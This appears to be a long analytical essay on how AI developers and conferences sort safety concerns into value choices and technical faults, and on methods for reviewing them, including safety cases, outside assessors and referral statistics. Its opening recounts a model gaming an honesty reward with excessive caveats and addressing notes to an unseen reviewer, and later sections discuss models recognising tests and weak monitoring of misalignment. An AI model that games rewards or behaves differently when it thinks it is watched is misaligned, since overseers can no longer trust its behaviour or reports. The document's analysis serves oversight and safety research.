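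Anthropic also caught a milder case during training. It reversed three days of training in February 2026, according to its August 31 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which is the only account outsiders have. Staff noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that had never mentioned one. The model had also learned to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. Someone who read only those answers might have thought the model unusually scrupulous.

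Anthropic went back to a version of the model that hadn't yet learned these habits, changed the tasks and resumed training. During the April freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for various faults and returned them to training only after repairing them. Going back three days is relatively easy when nobody outside the company is using the model. If the same habits turn up after release, engineers may need weeks to find the cause, and someone has to decide whether customers can keep using the model in the meantime.

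## Review methods that catch errors in both directions

Anthropic reversed those three days of training because staff noticed something odd in the model's code. A company can depend less on chance by assigning people to check how it has classified a concern before it closes the case. Most methods for this come from universities, standards bodies and older safety-critical industries. They tend to be good at finding either a neglected value choice or an unrepaired fault, but rarely both.

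### Joint review

In a joint review, an engineer and an ethics or policy reviewer read the same concern and evidence, such as the conversation logs and the model version. Before they talk, each writes down whether the concern involves a fault with a testable fix and whether it involves a value choice. They then compare their answers and assign each resulting task to a named person.

For the chatbot that drops the subject of outside help when a suicidal user refuses it, the two might write this:

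| | Engineer | Policy reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a fault? | Yes, because last month's version kept recommending help | Unsure, because one transcript can't show it |
| Is there a value choice? | No, because the chatbot should obviously keep recommending help | Yes, because someone must decide how often to press a person who has said no |

The engineer's second answer would lead to treating an ethical question as a technical one, because the engineer has decided how persistent the chatbot should be without realizing it. A policy reviewer working alone might have made the opposite error by starting a long discussion of autonomy without knowing that last month's version behaved differently.

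Reviewers who discuss a concern before writing down what they know may never discover the gaps in each other's knowledge. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, gave members of small groups different facts about candidates in a student election. The groups often failed to choose the candidate favoured by the full set of facts. The researchers attributed this to groups' tendency to discuss what everyone already knows. An engineer and a policy reviewer help each other mainly through knowledge they don't share, so it makes sense for each to write down what they know before they talk. But the study tested students choosing candidates, and nobody has published a trial of joint review on AI safety concerns.

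Anthropic's November paper on safety tests suggests a related division of labour. According to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, technical researchers would work out how to sample and score a model's answers, and the specialists would decide what to look for. That is better than leaving the whole test to engineers, but if each group does only its own part, nobody checks whether the scoring method still measures what the specialists intended. Joint review avoids this by having both people answer both questions.

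The engineer may need help with the ethical question. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking whether a model could harm people "regardless of if it fails or succeeds". An engineer can answer that without training in philosophy, and the question draws attention to harm from a system that works as designed.

Joint review fails when one reviewer outranks the other, or when both are so busy that they copy last week's answers. The reviewers may also make the same mistakes, although a company can measure how often this happens. If the reviewers still disagree after discussing a concern, the safest rule is to treat it as mixed until someone with authority decides.

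### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

University ethics boards mainly protect the people who take part in research. A project with no human participants may therefore never reach one, even if its results would make mass surveillance easier. Stanford set up a separate panel to cover that gap, and *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes the panel's first year.

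A funding programme chose the AI proposals it wanted to support. The researchers then wrote a short statement about the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them. A panel of academics from several fields read the statement and either accepted it or wrote back with questions and suggestions. The programme released the money only after this review was complete.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller ones. It sent back 16 of them (39%) for further discussion, including all six large proposals and ten of the smaller ones, and eventually supported every project. The problems it raised most often included harm to minority groups, possible misuse and unrepresentative data.

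In a survey, 58% of the researchers who replied said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all of them were willing to go through it again. The sample was small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 58% figure is wide, from 37% to 77%.

These results are encouraging, since researchers could easily have found the process annoying. But they rest on what researchers said about their own work, and the design changes may not have made anyone safer. In a stronger study, independent experts would compare the plans from before and after the review without knowing which was which. The panel's support for every proposal is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that the panel persuaded people to improve weak plans or that it was unwilling to reject any.

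A company could copy the method by withholding computing power or launch approval until a team finished the exchange. This should catch ethical concerns that have been mistaken for technical ones, because the people building the system have to describe its effects in their own words and someone outside the team replies. It is less likely to catch technical problems that have been mistaken for ethical ones. Panellists read a proposal rather than error logs, so they may ask for a better statement of principles when the project has a fault that an engineer could fix.

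### Turning a value into a requirement with IEEE 7000

IEEE, a professional body for engineers, published the standard IEEE 7000 in 2021 to help teams build stated values into a system. The team first describes how people will use the system and whom it will affect. It then asks those people, or their representatives, what they might gain or lose. A specialist called a value lead helps with this, and management decides which values take priority. The team turns those values into requirements and records which value each requirement comes from.

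Suppose the value is a user's dignity and the system is the same chatbot:

| Step | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Value | Dignity |
| Meaning in this setting | The chatbot neither badgers nor abandons someone who refuses outside help |
| Value requirement | After a refusal, the chatbot takes the person's reasons seriously and keeps help available |
| System requirement | Within two replies, it asks what makes seeking help difficult, and it doesn't repeat the same crisis message in consecutive replies |
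| Test | Trained raters read 500 scripted conversations, and at least 475 of them must meet the system requirement |

The requirement would correct a weakness, since the chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested rarely asked that question. An engineer who later wanted to delete the test could also see from the record that it was there to protect dignity.

But the lower rows of the table leave out much of the value. A chatbot could pass by asking every user the same stock question, which some people would find humiliating. People also disagree about what dignity requires. One user may want the chatbot to respect a refusal, while another may feel abandoned if it gives up easily. The pass mark of 475 is also a value choice, because it allows failure in up to 25 conversations about suicide.

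Smith and colleagues advise teams to list the nuance they may lose when they turn a goal into a machine-learning task. For this test, the list would include whether users feel respected, which scripted conversations can't show. Keeping the list beside the test results would make it harder for a manager to claim that passing the test proves the product protects dignity.

IEEE 7000 should catch, early on, cases where a team treats an ethical concern as technical. It can also catch some cases of the reverse error, because a team that complains about "disrespect" has to say what the software does wrong. But if the team forgets the value behind a test and optimises for the test itself, it ends the process by treating an ethical concern as technical again. The published evidence is mostly case studies, some by people who helped develop the standard. These can show that teams are able to follow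 the steps, but not that their products do less harm than other teams' products.

### Impact assessments

An impact assessment starts from the people a system could affect. ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, gives guidance on carrying one out. The assessors gather information about the system's purpose, data, model and setting, then consider its likely benefits and harms, including those from failure and foreseeable misuse. They write a record of these effects and the measures the organisation will take. Someone with authority approves the record, and the organisation reviews it when circumstances change.

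The standard covers both intended use and failure, so an assessment can in principle catch errors in both directions. An assessment of the hypothetical assistant for lonely people should mention both users who see less of their friends because they like the product and users whose private memories leak because of a fault.

An assessment depends heavily on who does it. A product team can fill in every heading without speaking to a lonely person. It can also list "emotional dependence" as a harm and "user education" as the measure against it, which sounds responsible but leaves most decisions unmade. ISO/IEC 42005 offers guidance but doesn't set a universal limit on acceptable harm, so the company still has to choose one.

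There is little evidence that such assessments improve AI products, and Microsoft's hand-picked case studies are not enough to show that they do. The assessments do give later reviewers written predictions to check against what happened. They are more useful when those predictions are specific, for example about how many users will talk to the assistant for more than three hours a day.

### Safety cases

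A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, so a reviewer can challenge one part without having to accept or reject the whole argument.

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach to the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025. They concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk that the models' own misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and a review by METR.

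Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a more elaborate argument about *misalignment*, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. These are some of its claims:

| Subject | Anthropic's claim |
|---|---|
| Covert abilities | Models are unlikely to have strong ones |
| Harm from known misalignment | The expected harm is low |
| Severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found | It is very unlikely |
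| Catastrophic harm if such misalignment exists | Anthropic is somewhat likely to mitigate it |

This layout makes the weak point easy to find. If a model were severely misaligned and nobody had detected it, Anthropic claims only that it would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The overall argument therefore depends heavily on such misalignment being rare, or on the model being too weak to do much harm.

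Anthropic supports the claim that it is rare with four smaller claims, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models and direct tests. None of the four is as strong as the conclusion they support. Together, moderate pieces of evidence can make a strong case, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose two tests would each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their failures are independent, both will miss it 4% of the time. If they fail in the same cases, because the model recognises both tests, both will miss it 20% of the time, and the second test adds nothing. Anthropic says one limitation of the report is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

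Safety cases are good at catching technical questions that have been mistaken for ethical ones, because an employee who trusts a model for seeming honest must find evidence that someone else can check. Safety cases are less good at exposing value choices, because the most important one may be implicit in the words "safe enough". Engineers can estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but testing cannot establish that the people outside the company who would bear much of the harm accept that risk.

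### What outside assessors can see and publish

Employees who review their own company's safety case may want it to succeed, so developers have begun to allow outside review. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic wants evaluators to see that information and then publish their reasoned conclusions.

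Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier of access, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, still need permission to publish.

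OpenAI followed in November by signing agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the organisations can use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including unreleased models, source code and training data. But each has a limited task, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Important limit |
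|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of tests for alignment | Six weeks, and no public results about internal-only models |
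| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Apollo's terms, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let OpenAI redact confidential evidence but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. This restriction protects OpenAI from having office gossip published as fact, but it also gives the company some control over evidence from the people most likely to know about a problem.

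In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that employees help assessors find their blind spots. She objected that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Those terms are reasonable for a pilot, but they fall well short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September.

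The assessors' tasks limit which errors they can find. All four study how models behave or whether technical safeguards work, so they may well find a fault that OpenAI has missed or explained away. None will consider whether OpenAI should alert a suicidal teenager's parents. thezvi also points out that none is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, where outsiders would be especially useful. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general says were 80 incidents involving a loss of control.

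Keeping assessors independent is also difficult. OpenAI and Anthropic choose their own assessors and can decline to renew an agreement. METR takes no money from AI labs, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that a co-author of one METR assessment received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. METR now requires recusal in such cases. Accenture's position is more awkward because it and Anthropic each say they expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic admits that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation, and a joint investment of that size makes the question urgent.

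Redactions can also leave readers with little to check. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that AI development there was going roughly twice as fast as before. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where they have to take its word.

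Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speedup could help others go faster and make the risks worse. McCandlish explained this value choice openly, but it would be easier to trust if someone without a commercial interest in secrecy had made it.

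### Accepting a conclusion but not the reasons

Outside assessors can be useful even when they agree with the company. In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) accepted that rating as METR's best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It was much less positive about the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

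They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. They had seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made its monitoring look weaker to them than the public evidence suggested.

A form that covered only whether the risk was low would have recorded this as agreement. But the reason the risk is low determines how long the conclusion holds. If good safeguards keep a model safe, a somewhat stronger model may be safe too, but if the model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the conclusion may not hold for the next release. The review therefore identified a technical problem that a rating of "low" could easily have hidden.

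This review was fairly light and took place before METR's staff received their current access. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their text or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. This is good evidence that Anthropic tolerated criticism on this occasion, but assessors shouldn't have to rely on a developer's tolerance to criticize it.

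In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed with Anthropic only in part. It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of July 15, but disagreed about whether it was time to prepare for more danger, because it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

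### Reopening a closed case

A company should write down what would prove it wrong when it closes a concern. Without such a note, people who want to reopen the case have to argue first about whether they are allowed to. Several kinds of event should be enough:

- Someone shows that a fact behind the decision was false.
- The model becomes more capable, or the company gives it new tools or a new group of users.
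- The same harm happens again after the repair has passed its test.
- People affected by a value choice describe a harm that nobody considered when making it.

Anthropic's August report contains an example of the first kind. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not cover those conversations for eleven months. Anyone who had closed a concern because they assumed the filters were always running would need to review it again, even if no contractor had asked for anything dangerous.

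A fault that recurs deserves a wider investigation than it got the first time, as Redwood Research argued about Anthropic's training accidents. Fixing each occurrence separately treats a problem with the whole process as a series of unrelated bugs.

METR already applies a version of this rule to its own opinions. In March, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and promised a new review if later changes materially affected its views. In May, METR (2026) made the same promise about a report on automated research, published both its original and updated reviews, and explained the differences.

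However, METR can only reopen its own review and can't make Anthropic reconsider a release. A company should let the person who raised the concern, a reviewer who disagreed with the outcome and an outside assessor each demand a second look if they bring new evidence. Employees who use a whistleblower channel should keep the same right. People harmed by the product also need a way to ask for a second look, because they are the most likely to notice that a repair hasn't worked.

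A right to request that a closed case be reopened could attract people who just dislike the answer they got. Requiring them to present new evidence or point out a mistake in the old reasoning should deter most of them. Someone other than the person who closed the case should decide whether the request qualifies, since most people dislike finding fault with their own decisions.

### Formality, delay and handing ethics to someone else

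Many engineers have filled in forms that nobody read, so they have good reason to suspect that review becomes a formality. *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) found that companies don't apply ethical guidelines well enough in everyday work. The researchers interviewed seven practitioners, surveyed 51 and checked their findings with four industry experts. They recruited many participants through their own contacts, so the study can't show how common the problem is, but its findings fit the accounts of engineers in Widder and colleagues' study.

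A review is more than a formality if it can change or stop the work it examines, and more paperwork won't give it that power. A company can show that its reviews have this power by publishing how often they use it. The Stanford panel had it because researchers had to complete its review before they received funding.

Review slows work down, and sometimes the delay hurts people. A company shouldn't keep a dangerous chatbot running during a review. It can apply a temporary fix at once and review the value choice afterwards. It can also match the method to the concern. A joint review might take an hour, whereas METR's assessment of Anthropic's research took four people 11 weeks. A broken crisis-line checker shouldn't wait that long, but a company shouldn't decide whether to release a dangerous model after only an hour's review.

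It is harder to prevent engineers from leaving ethics to others, because some review methods encourage it. Smith and colleagues suggest appointing people to examine the decisions at every stage of a project and serve as the "responsible party" for ethics. Someone needs that responsibility, but colleagues may take the appointment as permission to stop thinking about ethics themselves. An engineer who only supplies data to an outside assessor can make the same mistake.

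Rani and colleagues recommend that practitioners develop both ethical and technical competence. Few people will become experts in both, but an engineer only needs to know enough to recognise a value choice and refer it, and an ethics reviewer enough to ask whether the software has a bug. Joint review and the Stanford process both help because they require the people who build the system to write about its effects before anyone else takes over.

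### How the methods compare

The ratings below are judgements based on how each method works and what its users have published. "Weak" describes the evidence, so a method with that label may still work well.

| Method | Catches ethical-as-technical errors? | Catches technical-as-ethical errors? | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint review | Yes, if the reviewers have equal standing | Yes, if the engineer can see the logs | Weak: experiments on group decisions in other settings |
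| Ethics and Society Review | Yes, before work begins | Rarely | Moderate for changing plans, weak for preventing harm: one year of surveys and interviews |
| IEEE 7000 | Yes, unless the test replaces the value | Sometimes, by making a vague complaint specific | Weak: mostly case studies |
| Impact assessment | Yes, if affected people take part | Sometimes, if it examines failures in detail | Weak: guidance and selected company cases |
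| Safety case | Rarely, because "safe enough" can conceal the choice | Yes, by demanding evidence for each claim | Moderate for exposing weak arguments: METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports |
| Outside assessors | Only if their task includes value choices | Yes, within the evidence they can see | Moderate for finding weaknesses, weak for changing what companies do |
| Reopening closed cases | Yes, if affected people can demand it | Yes, especially when a fault returns | Weak: single incidents |

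## How to measure sorting errors and decide when to refer

A developer could gather much better evidence about its sorting than outsiders can, because it has the reports, the logs and the record of who closed each case. It can also ask people to sort the same concerns again and see where their answers differ. To use that evidence to improve its sorting, it needs a rule for when to refer a concern and a way to estimate how many it has missed.

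### When to refer a concern

If triage staff sent every concern to an ethics reviewer, the reviewers would have too little time to consider each one properly. Microsoft's teams submitted about 48 generative AI cases a week. But if staff refer only concerns that obviously involve a value choice, they will miss the value choices that look like ordinary bugs.

Let *p* be the chance that a concern contains a value choice. Let Cr be the cost of referring a concern that doesn't contain one, and Cm the cost of failing to refer one that does. Referring has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × Cr, because it is wasted only if there is no value choice. Not referring has an expected cost of *p* × Cm. Referring is therefore cheaper when

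*p* × Cm > (1 − *p*) × Cr

which rearranges to

*p* > Cr / (Cr + Cm)

If, for example, a miss is 19 times as bad as a needless referral, the threshold for referring is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. An engineer who is 90% sure that a concern is purely technical should still refer it, because the 10% chance that it isn't is twice the threshold.

The formula doesn't determine how serious each kind of error is. A company can calculate what an hour of a reviewer's time costs, but it has to decide how many hours it would spend to avoid mishandling one report about a suicidal user. That is a value choice, so someone with authority should set the ratio and explain it. If an engineer enters 19 because the software requires a number, the company has made an ethical-as-technical error, which the tool was supposed to prevent.

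One ratio won't suit every concern. For example, a ratio of 999 for reports about suicide would lower the threshold to 0.1%, so staff would refer nearly all of them. A ratio of 3 for complaints about rude jokes would raise the threshold to 25%.

The chance *p* is also hard to judge. A developer can estimate it by grouping similar concerns and using the share of each group in which earlier reviews found a value choice, rather than trusting each person's guess.

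### One screener or two

In an illustrative batch of 1,000 concerns, 100 contain a value choice. A screener with a *sensitivity* of 70% flags 70 of those 100 and misses 30. If the screener also has a *specificity* of 90%, they correctly leave alone 810 of the other 900 and refer 90 needlessly. If a miss is still 19 times as bad as a needless referral, these errors are together as bad as 30 × 19 + 90 = 660 needless referrals.

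A second, equally skilled screener can help or hurt, depending on how the company combines their answers. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss a given value choice 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), and both will wrongly flag a given harmless concern 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1).

| Referral policy | Value choices missed | Needless referrals | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screener flags it | 30 | 90 | 660 |
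| Either of two screeners flags it | 9 | 171 | 342 |
| Both screeners flag it | 51 | 9 | 978 |
| Refer everything | 0 | 900 | 900 |

Requiring both screeners to agree costs more than referring everything. The rule might still be popular, because ethics reviewers would see very few false alarms and the 51 misses would go unnoticed.

When only one of the two screeners flags a concern, the chance that it contains a value choice is about 21%. This is well above the 5% threshold, so one flag is enough to justify referral. When neither flags it, the chance is about 1%. Requiring both flags would be better only if a miss were less than about four times as bad as a needless referral.

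The table leaves out the second screener's time. Adding a second screener saves 318 units over 1,000 concerns, so it is worthwhile only if each extra screening takes less than about a third of the time a needless referral takes. That seems achievable if a screening takes five minutes and a referral takes an hour.

The larger problem is the assumption that the screeners' mistakes are independent. Two engineers who took the same course, use the same checklist and have the same manager will tend to overlook the same things. Suppose each screener misses 30 value choices and raises 90 false alarms, and that they share 20 of the misses and 60 of the false alarms. Referring a concern when either screener flags it then misses 20 value choices and produces 120 needless referrals, for a total of 500. The second screener still helps, but only half as much as if their mistakes were independent. Pairing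 an engineer with a policy reviewer, as in joint review, should make their mistakes overlap less than pairing two engineers.

The same method works for technical faults. Here *p* is the chance that a concern contains a fault, and the threshold depends on the burden of a needless engineering check and the harm of an unrepaired fault. An ethics reviewer who receives a complaint about a preachy chatbot should ask an engineer to check the logs whenever *p* exceeds this threshold. The threshold may be very low, since a log search can take minutes. Staff need to apply the rule separately to faults and to value choices.

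### How much two reviewers really agree

Before relying on its screeners, a developer can ask two of them to sort the same concerns without seeing each other's answers. Suppose they sort 100 concerns with these illustrative results:

| | Reviewer B says ethical | Reviewer B says technical |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A says ethical** | 20 | 10 |
| **Reviewer A says technical** | 10 | 60 |

The two reviewers agree on 80 of the 100 concerns, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. Each reviewer calls 30% of the concerns ethical and 70% technical. If they assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would both say "ethical" 9% of the time and both say "technical" 49% of the time, so they would agree on 58% of the concerns.

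*Cohen's kappa* measures how far they got beyond luck, as a share of how far they could have got:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. *Variation in severe postpartum hemorrhage management*, a study of obstetricians' decisions, uses a common scale on which 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement.

The correction matters most when value choices are rare. Suppose the reviewers had agreed on 2 ethical and 78 technical concerns and again split the other 20 evenly. They would still agree 80% of the time, but kappa would be only about 0.05. A manager who saw "80% agreement" in both reports would think the two pairs of reviewers were equally reliable. A developer should calculate kappa separately for faults and for value choices, and publish it with the full table.

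Kappa can't show that anyone is right. Two engineers who both treat every question about persistence as a bug would agree perfectly.

### Estimating what everybody missed

*Capture-recapture*, a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, can also estimate how many concerns were missed. Ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, then count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

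Suppose two reviewers search the same records for value choices. One finds 40, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 20 of the second reviewer's 30, which suggests that the first reviewer finds about two-thirds of all the value choices in the records. If 40 is two-thirds of the total, the total is about 60. Between them, the reviewers found 50 different value choices, so they probably missed about 10.

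The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The reviewers searched the same records and worked independently. If they share blind spots, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.
- Every concern was about equally easy to find. Obscure ones that neither reviewer would ever notice also make the estimate too low.
- Everything on the lists is a real value choice. False alarms rarely match, so they reduce the overlap and make the estimate too high.

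Checking closed cases directly avoids some of these problems. The single screener in the batch of 1,000 cleared 840 concerns, 30 of them wrongly, but the company wouldn't know that. It could pick 100 of the 840 at random and ask experienced reviewers to reassess them without seeing the original label. If the reviewers found four value choices, the company would estimate that it had missed about 34 among the 840. Because the sample is small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 83.

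### What happened when conferences flagged papers

AI companies don't publish data like this, but AI research conferences do. At NeurIPS, one of the largest, technical reviewers do the triage. Their main job is to judge a paper's technical merit, but they can also flag it for ethics review. Ethics reviewers then advise on possible harms, and the main programme committee still decides whether to accept the paper (NeurIPS, 2026).

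Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) report in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions (2.9%). In 97% of those cases, only one reviewer had flagged the paper. NeurIPS also sent 882 papers to two independent committees that year. One committee's reviewers flagged 23 papers and the other's flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

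The two sets of reviewers agreed on about 96% of the 882 papers, mostly because neither set flagged many. Kappa is about 0.11, barely better than chance. A capture-recapture estimate puts the number of papers that needed flagging at about 169, four times the 42 that anyone flagged. That estimate is probably much too high, since many flags were false alarms, and it is imprecise because both sets flagged only three of the same papers. Even so, it is hard to conclude from these numbers that the reviewers were finding most of the papers that needed attention.

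Among flagged papers with two ethics reviews, both reviewers found an issue in about 39%, neither did in about 35%, and they disagreed on the remaining 26%. If the disagreements fell evenly between the two reviewers, kappa is about 0.49. The ethics reviewers agreed with each other much more than the technical reviewers did, although the two groups reviewed different mixes of papers.

Reviewers flagged some papers wrongly and missed others. Some flagged papers for ethics review because the results were poorly presented, which is a technical weakness. Others sent plagiarism cases to ethics reviewers because the form wrongly listed plagiarism as an example. Late keyword searches found papers that nobody had flagged, including some on surveillance and some that used datasets their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. A developer could run similar searches on its closed cases with almost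 no effort.

The form caused problems again the next year. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that reviewers flagged 419 papers in the main track but didn't specify the kind of issue for 115 of them. The organisers read all 115 and found no apparent issue in 103. Reviewers couldn't write in a reason beyond the listed categories. In the datasets and benchmarks track, where every flag had a category, ethics reviewers confirmed issues in 31 of 81 papers (38%). They judged 25 of those issues serious and another four severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance.

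The referral rule suggests that reviewers are not flagging too many papers, despite those rates. In the illustrative batch, the policy with the lowest total loss was to refer a paper when either screener flagged a concern, and only 35% of those referrals contained a value choice. If missing a value choice is much worse than making an unnecessary referral, most referrals from a good screening process will be false alarms.

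The number of flags alone is a poor measure of errors. NeurIPS (2023) reported that the flag rate had fallen from 4.37% to 3.77% and took this as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. Reviewers could equally have been paying less attention, or a new requirement to name a category could have discouraged careless flags. The rate rose to 5.48% in 2024, when reviewers flagged 958 papers (NeurIPS, 2024). Neither year's figures include how many flags the ethics reviewers upheld.

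A quick second look can remove many false alarms. Reviewers flagged 391 papers at the 2024 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) says that ethics chairs looked at nearly all of them and identified 75 for full review. Only one of the 56 decisions it lists was "no issue". The screening spared the specialists a lot of work, but the report doesn't mention anyone rechecking a sample of the papers the chairs let through, so the number of misses is unknown.

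ICLR, another large AI conference, wrote down its sorting rules in 2023. Programme chairs went through 190 flagged papers, handled the plagiarism cases themselves and sent papers with possibly offensive language to an ethics committee. They referred a potentially biased model only if someone had deployed it or it could do immediate harm. They also referred anything too tricky to settle, which is a sensible default when missing an ethical concern does more harm than making an unnecessary referral.

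### Whether a referral changes anything

The referral rule depends on the assumption that reviewers will do something useful with the value choices they receive. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) tested a version of that assumption in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*. They found 2,498 flagged ICLR submissions between 2022 and 2026, searched for rejected or withdrawn papers that had been resubmitted elsewhere, and compared the versions of 446 of them.

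| What the authors changed in response to the concern | Papers |
|---|---|
| Nothing the researchers could see | 217 |
| Mainly the wording, such as the discussion of harms | 153 |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 |

So 83% left the criticised methods and procedures unchanged. In a closer reading of 25 cases, Nishi and colleagues found that some authors made concessions while reviewers could still change their scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection. A new panel might never raise the issue, since usually only one of three to five reviewers had noticed it. The study may understate the effect of flags because it can't count authors who abandoned a project over one. Some of the changes it did count may have had nothing to do with the flag.

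Weak reviews also raise the threshold for referral. If reviewers resolve only a share *r* of the value choices they receive, the threshold becomes Cr / (Cr + *r* × Cm). With a cost ratio of 19 and an *r* of 17%, it rises from 5% to about 24%. A company that simply followed the formula would refer fewer concerns when it should be fixing its reviews. It should therefore track what happens after each referral, and carry unresolved concerns forward when the product gets a new name or a new team. Nishi and colleagues similarly recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit a paper.

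### When ethics boards judge the same case

All these measurements are harder to interpret if the experts disagree on the right answer. Universities and hospitals have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI companies have.

Plous and Herzog (2001), in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, asked 50 American committees for three animal behaviour protocols each and had a second committee review each protocol. The two committees' decisions on the 150 protocols were statistically unrelated. When one committee rejected a protocol, the other usually approved it. The second committees tended to be harsher, perhaps because nothing depended on their decisions, but their harshness didn't fully explain the result.

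Committees that review research on people do somewhat better. Angell, Sutton and colleagues (2007) compared decisions on 18 applications that each went to three British committees. The decisions were consistent on 11 applications and differed on seven, giving a kappa of 0.286. With so few applications, the true level of agreement could be no better than chance.

In *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, Trace and Kolstoe (2017) analysed the minutes of three exercises in which many English committees considered the same study. They looked at the committees' reasons as well as their verdicts.

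| Study | Committees | Outcome | Average share of a committee's points that most committees also raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections | 15 | 9 provisional opinions, 6 unfavourable | 23% |
| Sleep boxes for newborn babies | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 35% |
| Blood transfusion in premature babies | 12 | 9 eventually favourable, 3 unfavourable | 32% |

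Only one of the 47 committees spent more than half its points on issues that most of the others had noticed. The minutes also contained no clear reason why similar discussions ended in different verdicts.

In the transfusion study, the committees didn't know they were part of a test, and the researchers could answer their questions. Some committees that did know raised far more points than usual, and others raised hardly any. A developer testing its triage should therefore add some invented concerns to the normal queue. It should tell staff beforehand that it occasionally does this, make sure the invented cases don't take reviewers away from urgent reports, and use the results to improve the process rather than to punish people.

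### Who decides what the right label is

*Consistency of judgements on animal research protocols*, a commentary on Plous and Herzog's study, observes that people generally assume there is a "right" answer and that a good committee will usually find it. Calculating a sensitivity of 70% depends on the same assumption, because somebody must first decide which 100 of the 1,000 concerns contain a value choice. If that person is an engineer with a narrow idea of ethics, the screeners who think like them will get the best scores.

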